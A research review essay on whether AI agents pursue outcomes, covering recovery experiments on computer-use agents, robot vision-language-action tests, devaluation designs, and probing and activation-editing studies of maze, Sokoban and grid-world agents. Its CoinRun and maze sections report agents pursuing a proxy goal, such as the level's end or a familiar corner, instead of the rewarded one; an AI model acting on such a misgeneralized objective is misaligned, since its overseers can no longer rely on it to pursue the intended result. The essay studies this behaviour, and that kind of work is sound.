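Extra steps should not make it harder for an agent to get back to a screen. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't fix the agents' weakness at recovery, but the top three agents in the table seem at least as likely to have often undone the error early and then moved on with the task. The scores can't show which happened, because they are based only on the last screen.

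Twelve human annotators reviewed disputed cases and agreed with the full measure more often than with simpler versions of it. But they were instructed to decide whether the agent had restored the earlier state, and to mark a failure if, for example, a different tab was active. Their agreement shows that the measure captures restoration, but not whether the agent was still pursuing the task.

Restoring earlier states also had no clear effect on whether agents finished tasks. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure to full OSWorld runs, success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. With only two runs of each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

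Returning an agent to a state before its error can help if this is done accurately and not left to the agent. On tasks that EvoCUA had failed, replaying its actions up to a point before the error and letting it continue from there worked better than starting again, at least when it had few attempts.

An experimenter could instead let the agents continue from the injected error until they stop, and count how often they finish the task. The benchmarks already include programs that check whether a task is finished.

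Recovery rose by a mean of 17.86 percentage points when the instructions asked for it, but this gain needs to be interpreted with similar care. Those instructions included a picture of the earlier screen and called it the goal state, so restoring the screen had become the task. The general-purpose agents improved most, so they could evidently do much of what restoration requires, and had mostly not done it before because nobody had asked. Their change in behaviour when the requested result changed is, if anything, mild evidence for outcome-seeking.

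EvoCUA improved little. Even with a detailed description of the earlier screen, it undid single errors in only 0% to 4.4% of OSWorld cases, depending on its settings, although it undid 14% to 20% on a set of Windows tasks. It completes more than half of ordinary OSWorld tasks, so it can clearly use menus and windows. It may have become poor at following instructions unlike those it trained on.

### How the computer-use agents learned

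Bang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on runs that only move towards completion may have made agents like EvoCUA worse at backtracking. This may not apply to reward training, because EvoCUA isn't a clear example of a reward-trained agent. According to *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model first imitated about 1,000 high-quality runs. It then attempted large numbers of artificial tasks, each with a program to check the result, and trained on its own successes.

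The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely than a rejected one. Xue and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning, but it used stored pairs of responses. They left large-scale reinforcement learning with live attempts to future work, after a preliminary trial on a different model. Results shaped EvoCUA's training by determining which runs it learned from, but much of the learning was still imitation.

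Some of the DPO pairs also complicate Bang and colleagues' explanation. These pairs begin on the screen just after a mistake. The rejected response continues as if nothing had gone wrong, while the preferred one notes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. EvoCUA was therefore trained to handle errors. But a remedy can go forward from the current screen to the result, so this training could make an agent better at finishing tasks without improving its ability to restore earlier screens.

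The evidence for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is more direct, since its developer, ByteDance Seed (2025), states that reinforcement learning significantly improved the model. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes an earlier version that learned first from corrected steps after errors, then through DPO on pairs of mistakes and corrections. In Bang and colleagues' tests, UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored earlier states more often than EvoCUA but finished far fewer tasks. The two models differ in size, starting point and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Bang and colleagues also didn't set out to compare training methods, and their five agents don't divide neatly into imitators and reward-trained agents.

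*GUITAR* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, with two versions of a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model that share a base model and a set of actions. One had supervised training, a form of imitation, and the other had DPO. Failures concentrated in mostly the same states for both versions, but the DPO version's failures shifted somewhat, and it didn't improve everywhere. This is one pair of models, and *GUITAR* draws no causal conclusion from it.

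A computer-use agent that was very good at restoring the screen after an error would not necessarily be outcome-seeking. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) presents a training programme in which agents learn to recognise their mistakes and undo wrong actions. Agents trained this way could learn to press "undo" out of habit when the screen looks wrong.

### Poor sight, poor skill or no goal

Someone who believes that these agents have goals can reply that the failures show only poor perception or skill. A person who knocks over a chair in a dark kitchen may still want a glass of water. The human scores in Pong and Boxing support this reply, since people who presumably wanted to win did no better than the agents that supposedly failed.

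A single failure to recover is weak evidence against outcome-seeking. Suppose an outcome-seeking agent in an unfamiliar state recognises its situation 50% of the time, and can carry out the necessary actions in 80% of those cases, so it recovers 40% of the time. If an agent with no outcome representation recovers 10% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.9 and lowers the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to 40%.

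Now suppose separate tests have shown that the agent can recognise this kind of situation and carry out the actions, each 95% of the time. An outcome-seeking agent would then recover in about 90% of cases. If the other agent's rate stays at 10%, a single failure lowers the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from what the experimenter checked beforehand.

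The existing studies contain only parts of such checks. The Amidar agent could move along lines, so it did not stand still for lack of that skill, but the activity of its last layer suggests that it didn't recognise the altered board. Several agents could restore a screen when Bang and colleagues gave them explicit instructions, so those agents did not completely lack the skill.

Blüml and colleagues' object-based agents partly test whether perception explains the failures, because they receive the positions of objects directly and don't have to pick them out from pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected them, as one would expect if the other agents' trouble with colour was perceptual. But most changes to how the games worked still lowered their scores a lot. Better information about the screen was evidently not enough to prevent this, though such an agent could still rely on the wrong object,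 as the Pong players did.

But if we explain every failure this way, as a problem of sight or skill, no behaviour could count against an agent's having a goal. And a goal that influences an agent only when the scene looks as it did in training is of little use for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. The person in the kitchen would find the water if someone turned on the light. The equivalent test for the Amidar agent would be to give it a description of the altered board that it could read correctly without further practice, and see whether it went to the unfilled segments.

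## Experiments that change the outcome

Shoving a robot arm as it carries a cup to a shelf doesn't move the shelf, so a correction copied from demonstrations still takes the cup to the right place. If someone instead moves the shelf half a metre while the arm is carrying the cup, a copied correction takes the cup to where the shelf used to be, whereas an arm that acts to get the cup onto the shelf takes it to the shelf's new position.

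Experiments that change the outcome can give much stronger evidence. With the invented numbers used earlier, a recovery from a shove raised the probability of outcome-seeking from 50% to only 53%. Suppose that after the shelf moves, an outcome-seeking arm gets the cup onto it 80% of the time, and an arm with no outcome representation does so 5% of the time, by luck. One success then raises the probability from 50% to 94%, and one failure lowers it to 17%.

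Both results depend on assumptions that often fail in practice. A failure, like a failed recovery, is much weaker evidence if the agent may not have perceived or understood the change. Success is also weaker evidence if the training contained such changes. If the demonstrations had included shelves in many positions, the other arm might succeed 70% of the time, and a success would raise the probability to 53%, no higher than the shove did.

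### Reaching for the old place

In the LIBERO benchmark, demonstrators performed each task 50 times with the objects in almost the same places, and the standard test barely changes the layout. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed it much more in *LIBERO-PRO*. They tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and report that all three scored above 90% on the ordinary tasks.

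In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues took the bottle away, the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm fetched the bottle as usual.

Some of these runs are weaker evidence than they seem. No demonstration shows an arm declining a task, so an imitator that detected the missing bottle would still have no suitable action to copy. Moving the bottle is a fairer test, because the arm can still achieve the result. When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time in its best group of tasks.

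Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond about 14 cm, and π0.5 beyond about 28 cm. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) later ran this test in *RageVLA*, and π0.5 succeeded about 60% of the time at 14 cm. An arm repeating a stored reach would miss an object moved that far, so π0.5 must adjust to the object's position to some extent. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorisation fits OpenVLA and π0 better than π0.5.

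Another of their tests keeps the scene the same but changes the requested result. The published scores on this test were close to zero, even for π0.5. However, Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark's code takes the instruction from the name of the task file, and this name stays the same when the task changes. With the usual software, a model therefore receives the old instruction while the scoring program checks for the new result, so a model that followed its instruction perfectly would fail.

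Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction the models on the public leaderboard had received. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 received the new instruction and succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. A 26% success rate is still poor, but the test may have caused much of the apparent failure.

### Instructions that make little difference

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need an instruction at all by giving a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's Object tasks, in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket, and fell significantly only on the longer tasks.

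Fei and colleagues then asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original item. OpenVLA-OFT did especially badly. Misunderstanding the new instruction is a less likely explanation, since a model that does equally well with a blank instruction probably wouldn't respond much to a new one.

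The models do use their cameras, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every image. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the success of several models only slightly, which they take as a sign that those models focus on the target. But moving the target lowered success much more. A policy that reaches for a familiar place would produce both of these last two results, because objects elsewhere on the table wouldn't affect its reach.

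In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every instruction with a phrase such as "do something". π0 still completed the original task in 26% of runs and π0.5 in 47%, compared with about 95% for both with the real instruction. π0 succeeded 43% of the time on the Object tasks but only 2% on the Goal tasks. The ten Goal tasks all take place in one scene, so the image doesn't show which one the experimenter wants.

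These tests show that a model can often complete a LIBERO task without the words that are supposed to specify it, but this is ambiguous evidence about outcome-seeking. If each training scene came with only one task, an outcome-seeking agent could also infer the intended result from the scene. π0 does use language, since its success rate fell by more than two thirds when the real instruction was removed.

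Zhan and colleagues also developed a method that amplifies the difference an instruction makes to the model's output. It raised π0.5's success under the instruction "do something" to 69%, and to 99% on the Object tasks. They count this as greater robustness, but a model that almost always performs one particular task without being asked is probably inferring the task from the scene. That is a bad sign if the aim is to make it act on the requested result.

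### Training on moved objects

Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove the link between an object and its usual place. Their software generated new demonstrations by moving the objects at random and shifting the recorded hand movements to match. Leaving out rotation, the rule is

new hand position = old hand position + (new object position − old object position)

If the hand was 10 cm above a bottle in the original recording, the generated movement also places it 10 cm above the bottle, wherever the bottle now stands. The software ran each generated movement in simulation and kept it only if the task succeeded. It produced 132,610 training runs from 50 human demonstrations of each of 130 tasks.

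The resulting policy, RageVLA, has about a fifteenth as many parameters as π0.5. A separate perception network gives RageVLA a list of the objects in view and their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object 28 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for π0.5.

They also checked whether RageVLA was repeating stored movements. They left the objects in their ordinary places and the camera images unchanged, but gave each object in the list the next object's position. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A stored movement would have worked in that layout, so the policy must have been using the positions in the list.

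Singh and Kanjilal report how often the arm succeeded, but not how often it reached for the false position, which would be more convincing. Their training sometimes left the list out but never scrambled it, so part of the drop in success could be a general breakdown in an unfamiliar situation.

It is harder to tell whether the random placements made RageVLA sensitive to the outcome or only widened its coverage. The table shows RageVLA's success on the two LIBERO-PRO tests that change where objects are or which result the model should produce. For new tasks, the π0.5 figures come from the re-evaluation that used the new instruction.

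| LIBERO tasks | π0.5, objects swapped | RageVLA, objects swapped | π0.5, new task | RageVLA, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: put a named item in a basket | 17% | 94% | 10% | 96% |
| Long: several steps | 8% | 51% | 18% | 42% |
| Spatial: pick a bowl by its location | 20% | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| Goal: different results in one scene | 38% | 36% | 22% | 20% |

RageVLA does far better than π0.5 on the Object tasks, where a new task means taking a different item to the same basket. The random placements prepared it for this. On the Goal tasks, which depend most on the instruction, it does no better than π0.5. This pattern seems to reflect wide coverage of positions more than a general ability to act on any requested result. Singh and Kanjilal write that RageVLA doesn't understand goals outside its training distribution. They also didn't test the generated data and the list of positions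 separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Fei and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs with varied camera angles, lighting, instructions and background objects. The success rate with a shifted camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new data did not vary the arm's starting position, and the success rate from unfamiliar starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

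### A model that reasons before it moves

The strongest robot evidence for sensitivity to the outcome comes from a model that learned without demonstrations of the tasks. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model that can also process images. Before each move, the model writes out its reasoning, then states where the robot's hand should go. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

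They then tested a version trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. It succeeded 57.4% of the time when they asked for a new task in a familiar scene, and 57.5% when they swapped the positions of objects. Tang and colleagues compare the first figure with 0.75% for π0.5, which they took from *LIBERO-PRO*. That number may reflect the old-instruction problem, so the 26% from the re-evaluation is probably a fairer comparison, though the new model still succeeds about twice as often.

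RageVLA has similar averages on these tests, about 59% with swapped objects and 52% on new tasks, but it trained on huge numbers of rearranged scenes. Tang and colleagues' model is better evidence because its success can't be explained by training on those layouts; it never saw LIBERO's objects rearranged in this way. It also scored only 17 points lower than on the ordinary tasks, and many of its failures presumably come from clumsiness that affects those tasks too.

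The model's success also depends on its written reasoning. When Tang and colleagues set it to reason less before each move, its success on the ordinary tasks fell to 21.9%. We would expect this if the model works out each movement from the instruction and the scene. But it had trained only at the higher reasoning setting, so brief reasoning may have been unfamiliar. Tang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the altered tasks.

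It is less clear what produced the sensitivity. Tang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 learned by imitating demonstrations, whereas their model reasons about the task. The two also differ in size and in what they learned before any robot training. Qwen3.8-27B could already follow many kinds of written requests, so reward training may mainly have taught it to carry them out with a robot arm. If so, much of the sensitivity came from pretraining, which was mostly imitation of text. Either way, the model's actions change appropriately when the requested result changes, which is a large part of what outcome-seeking means.

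### Running past the coin

An agent that misses the requested result may still be pursuing another one. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, normally at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies well, but they ran to the end of the level and missed the coin.

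Langosco and colleagues call the goal that such an agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), an agent can acquire the wrong objective if its training is too narrow, or if something else coincides with the intended goal during training but not later. In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level coincided with reaching the coin during training.

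A recovery experiment in the original game would have been misleading. If an experimenter had repeatedly moved the agent back to the left, it would have run to the coin each time, and the experimenter might have concluded that it wanted the coin. Consistent recovery can therefore be evidence that an agent has a target, but that target may not be the one that training rewarded.

Moving the coin shows that the coin isn't the agent's target, but it doesn't prove that the end of the level is. An agent with a habit of running right and jumping over things would behave the same way. To distinguish this habit from aiming for the end of the level, an experimenter would have to move the end as well, for instance by putting it on the left. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches for the bottle's old position could be aiming at that place or repeating a movement that happens to end there.

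Success rates alone can hide this sort of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% collected by a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up some coins on the way, and *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may have collected more because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It is more telling that another agent, which had continued learning in the altered levels without any information about reward, turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

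Wider training helps here, and in one case the benefit extended to coin positions that training didn't include. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin more reliably if training sometimes placed it at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of the level, and the trained agents collected coins anywhere in the level. They had never seen a coin in the first 80% during training, so they can't simply have learned what to do for each position.

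RageVLA's random placements covered nearly the whole area the robot could reach, so the tests on it provide no comparable evidence. An agent could pass even the CoinRun test by following a rule such as "move towards the coin", without choosing its moves by their expected results.

### Making the result worthless

A rule of moving towards the coin passes any test that only moves the coin. Psychologists have a design that such a rule should fail, called outcome devaluation, which changes what the result is worth and leaves the scene alone. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the version associated with Adams and Dickinson's work from 1981:

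1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full.
3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food.

If the rat presses the lever because of the food it expects, it should now press less, but if the lever simply triggers pressing, the rat should continue. Experimenters withhold the food in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn from each new piece that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

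Rats given moderate training pressed a lever less after its outcome was devalued, while rats given extensive training often kept pressing. Training can evidently turn an action chosen for its result into a habit, at least in rats, so an agent that passes such a test early in training might fail it later.

A retrieval policy should fail a devaluation test because the scene looks the same, so the policy retrieves the same stored actions. A policy that follows the rule of moving towards a coin should fail for a similar reason.

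Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an experiment of this kind for language-model agents. They designed it to compare theories of compulsive behaviour in people and have not run it, but it could also help test whether an agent acts for its results. An agent earns rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent. Finally, the agent responds to the cues again without feedback.

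Unlike a rat, a language model has probably read about habits and about experiments like this one. Schulz and Scheuber therefore include an untrained copy that receives a description of the training. If it behaves like the trained agent, reading about the training was enough to produce the result. They also warn that the task is simple enough to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. They would rely mainly on disabling the network's path from cue to response, if researchers can find a separate one.

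The two ways of devaluing the outcome also have different weaknesses. An agent that stops after being told an outcome is worthless may have worked out that its action is now pointless, or it may have taken the statement as a request to stop. A silent change avoids this ambiguity, but the agent has to learn the new value through further training, which might weaken the response directly. The experimenter would have to keep the original cues and responses out of that training to prevent this.

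Devaluation is even harder with robots trained only by behaviour cloning, because their training never attached a value to anything. An experimenter could tell the robot that nobody needs the salad dressing any more. If it still fetched the bottle, it might be acting out of habit, or its demonstrations might never have paired such a sentence with leaving a bottle alone.

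## Looking inside the network for an outcome

Behavioural tests can leave it unclear whether an agent acts on an outcome or on something that accompanies it. Researchers can also look for a representation of the outcome directly, because it would be inside the agent's neural network, where they can record and change any value.

### Reading a variable and changing it

When a network processes an image or a text, each of its internal units takes a numerical value, called an activation. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some quantity from these activations, such as the position of a shelf. The simplest kind gives each possible answer k the score

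score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of activations and w(k) is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

If a probe predicts a quantity well on new examples, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network controls a robot arm that puts a cup on a shelf, and a clock hangs behind the shelf. A probe might be able to read the time from the network's activations, although the time has no effect on where the arm puts the cup. A large probe might also compute the quantity itself from other information in the activations.

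An intervention alters activations while the network is running. Researchers can add the probe's weights for a different answer, or copy in activations from another situation, which they call patching. If the arm then carries the cup to where the altered variable places the shelf, the network must be using that variable. The direction of the change matters because a big enough edit will disrupt almost any network, so we learn very little if the arm just drops the cup.

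*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measures how much a changed instruction alters a robotics model's activations and how much those activations affect the robot's movements. For words about direction, the two measures did not agree in one of the two models tested.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a map of a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The main behavioural measure was the share of optimal moves, meaning those on a shortest path to the goal.

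This share fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just heading for one particular corner. Keys had a larger effect. When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

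They then trained probes to predict what was in each square, using activations from just before the model began writing its reasoning. A linear probe was right about 39% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, and a more flexible one about 76%. The flexible probe found the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess for the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It located walls less reliably.

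Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. From activations recorded after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% from activations recorded before it. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only about 7% of runs. Random guessing would do so in 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because consecutive moves on a path often go in the same direction.

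Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map the probe decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from the lack of a goal. This comparison would be a good way to tell those two causes apart if the model were acting on the decoded map.

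There are reasons to doubt that it was. Averaged over grid sizes, 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid and only 83% on the decoded map. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (87% of the time on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). So many of the disagreements are probably the probe's errors. A wrong map will also make some mistakes look right by chance, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the match, but it also gave each move more ways to count as correct.

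The interventions didn't settle the question. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the best move, and patched activations from one grid into the other. Patching any one of the three layers tested never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed it, but this is less informative than it sounds, because replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is much like showing it a different grid, and replacing everything at the last position before the answer is much like supplying the answer.

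The goal's position can be read from inside this model, but nobody has isolated a variable for it that the model uses. The study also didn't push the agent off course, so it has no direct results on recovery.

### Redirecting a maze-solver

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, got much further with a smaller network. Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiments, had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

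In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict which way it would go with 82% accuracy from three distances. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the routes split, which helped predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for path length. If that choice depended only on the effort of reaching the cheese, straight-line distance should not affect it, since cheese behind a wall can be close but take a long time to reach.

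About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, Mini and colleagues saw high values wherever the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place.

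The researchers also edited a channel by hand. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. At 0.65 per move, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). Some of those moves were also likely without the edit. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

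The edited channels could represent either a result or a visual feature. They meet a loose definition of an outcome representation, because reaching the cheese was the rewarded result and editing them redirects behaviour. But they could equally represent "there is cheese here", in which case editing them is close to showing the network cheese that isn't there. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's usual effect on the activations was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. I would call the channels' content a visual feature that attracts the agent, though the network must also process it in a fairly sophisticated way, since the agent has to get round walls to reach the location.

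Mini and colleagues did not test recovery. In some mazes, they mapped the network's preferred moves from every open square, which indicates what it would do if someone put it there, but they used these maps to illustrate their edits, not to count successful returns.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. Two groups studied Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) networks, which learn the game by reinforcement learning and keep a memory laid out like the board. A DRC has no built-in procedure for searching ahead.

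In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The predicted directions often formed routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over the network's first few rounds of computation.

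To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations on the short route, and its weights for the direction of the long route at the start of that route. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size produced the long route at most 34% of the time on average.

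In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, using difficult standard levels and more kinds of probe. The F1 score in the table measures a probe's accuracy, where 100 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the agent's action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% |
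| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could read the next box fairly easily, but editing that variable had almost no effect, so a successful probe can't show that a network uses a variable. Of the four variables, the next target is the closest to an outcome, and editing it had the least effect. The variable that clearly controls behaviour in both studies represents a route.

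The weak effect of editing the next target may be due to the probe, however. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network but labelled its channels by inspection instead of using probes. On a more lenient measure, which counted an edit as successful if it could produce any suitable alternative move, editing the agent-movement channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the probe. The old probe had put some of its weight on channels that were only correlated with the agent's movements, so a failed edit may mean that the researchers edited the wrong part of the network.

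The 2025 study also traced how the network builds a route. Connections between channels start path segments at boxes and targets and extend them square by square. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network therefore settles on a route because that route links a box to a target, and this is much closer to outcome-seeking than a stored reaction to a scene would be.

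Taufeeque and Garriga-Alonso's group concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans by their expected value. The group's 2025 study instead calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and identifies a learned value that does not depend on route length. The later view has better evidence, but the published intervention scores cover planned moves and next actions, not the channels that mark the targets. They therefore omit the most direct test of an outcome variable, which is to make the network treat an empty square as a target.

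Sokoban also provides the nearest thing to a recovery test. In five hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route after the agent's first step, and each time the network formed a new route to the target. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three levels out of five. Taufeeque and colleagues report a similar result for disturbances inside the network. When they forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

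These are good examples of actions changing when the route to the result changes, but Bush and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of levels. The disturbances were new to the network, but a board with one extra wall still looks like an ordinary level, so the states were probably not far outside what its training covered.

Larger boards are a better test of whether the planning procedure generalizes, because the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After the 2024 team replaced its output stage, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller than those boards, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The procedure therefore works to some extent well outside the training data, though this tested solving levels, not recovering from disturbances.

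### Edits to robots and goal-seeking agents

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited activations in robot models to change their behaviour without further training, using OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real arm. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes work by Swann and colleagues that sorted the internal features of such models into those for movements that carry over between tasks and those memorised from single episodes, then checked some of them by intervention. This could help to separate replay from more general skill. But a reusable movement isn't an outcome, and a policy that blends demonstrations would also have many reusable movements.

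A closer candidate comes from an agent trained with contrastive representations, like the arms that learned to insert a peg from a single example of the finished state. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment in a simulated building with four rooms. The experimenters set the agent's representation of every position in one room to the negative of the goal's representation, and the agent then avoided that room in both training and testing. The edit changed how goal-like the room was to the agent without changing the building. However, the edit was in place during training, so the agent may simply have learned to stay away.

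### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this search rests on a mistake, because goal-directedness is not an objective property that a measurement could reveal. They say a goal can always be described more finely. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also argue that the goal need not be fully inside the mouse, since a mouse that looks only for something yellow might still, in effect, be looking for cheese. Finally, they cite work on mice whose neurons track progress through a task without encoding a particular goal.

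Their other main objection is that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is a fair reason to doubt that a universal goal detector would work, but it is weaker evidence against studies like those of the maze and Sokoban agents. In those studies, researchers examined what one network did with known inputs, then checked their interpretation by changing activations and watching the agent.

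An experiment can decide between rival explanations without a final definition of a goal. Suppose one explanation of a robot arm's behavior is that it repeats stored corrections, and another is that it moves the cup to whatever place an internal variable represents. If an experimenter changes the variable, the explanations predict different destinations, so where the cup ends up can favor one over the other. Philosophers who disagree about whether the arm really has a goal can still agree on that result. The same method can test how specific a goal is. For example, an experimenter can swap one piece of cheese for another to find out whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any cheese.

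Rajcic and Søgaard are partly open to this, since they accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. But the reply is limited because a comparison ranks only the explanations that researchers thought to include. And because a goal can take many internal forms, failing to find an outcome variable is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### The edit that would rule out interpolation

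To rule out interpolation, an experimenter would need to redirect a recovery from a state far from the training data by editing a candidate outcome variable. For example, researchers might train a robot arm to take cups to shelf A or shelf B and find a variable that seems to stand for the destination. They would then push the arm into a position unlike any in its demonstrations, without changing the scene or the instruction. The edit would have redirected the recovery if the arm reached A with the variable unchanged, but reached B when they repeated the push and set the variable to B.

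The unfamiliar position is essential because, near the demonstrations, the edit might only switch the arm from its stored movements for A to those for B, which a retrieval policy could do. Far from the demonstrations, no stored movement or blend of nearby ones would lead to either shelf except by luck.

The maze results come closest to this, and they are a little discouraging. The edits sent the agent to places that had never held cheese in training, but they worked less well the further those places were from its usual path to the top-right corner. We would expect this if the edits mostly adjusted familiar routes. But real cheese was more effective than the edits, so the edits themselves may be part of the problem.

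Even if an edit to the network redirects recovery from a distant state, the agent may only be reacting to its current state. For example, the straight-line imitator only reacts to its offset, but if someone adds 0.5 m to the drifting car's internal value for that offset, it will settle half a metre to one side of the lane centre, whether it starts 2 m or 0.2 m away.

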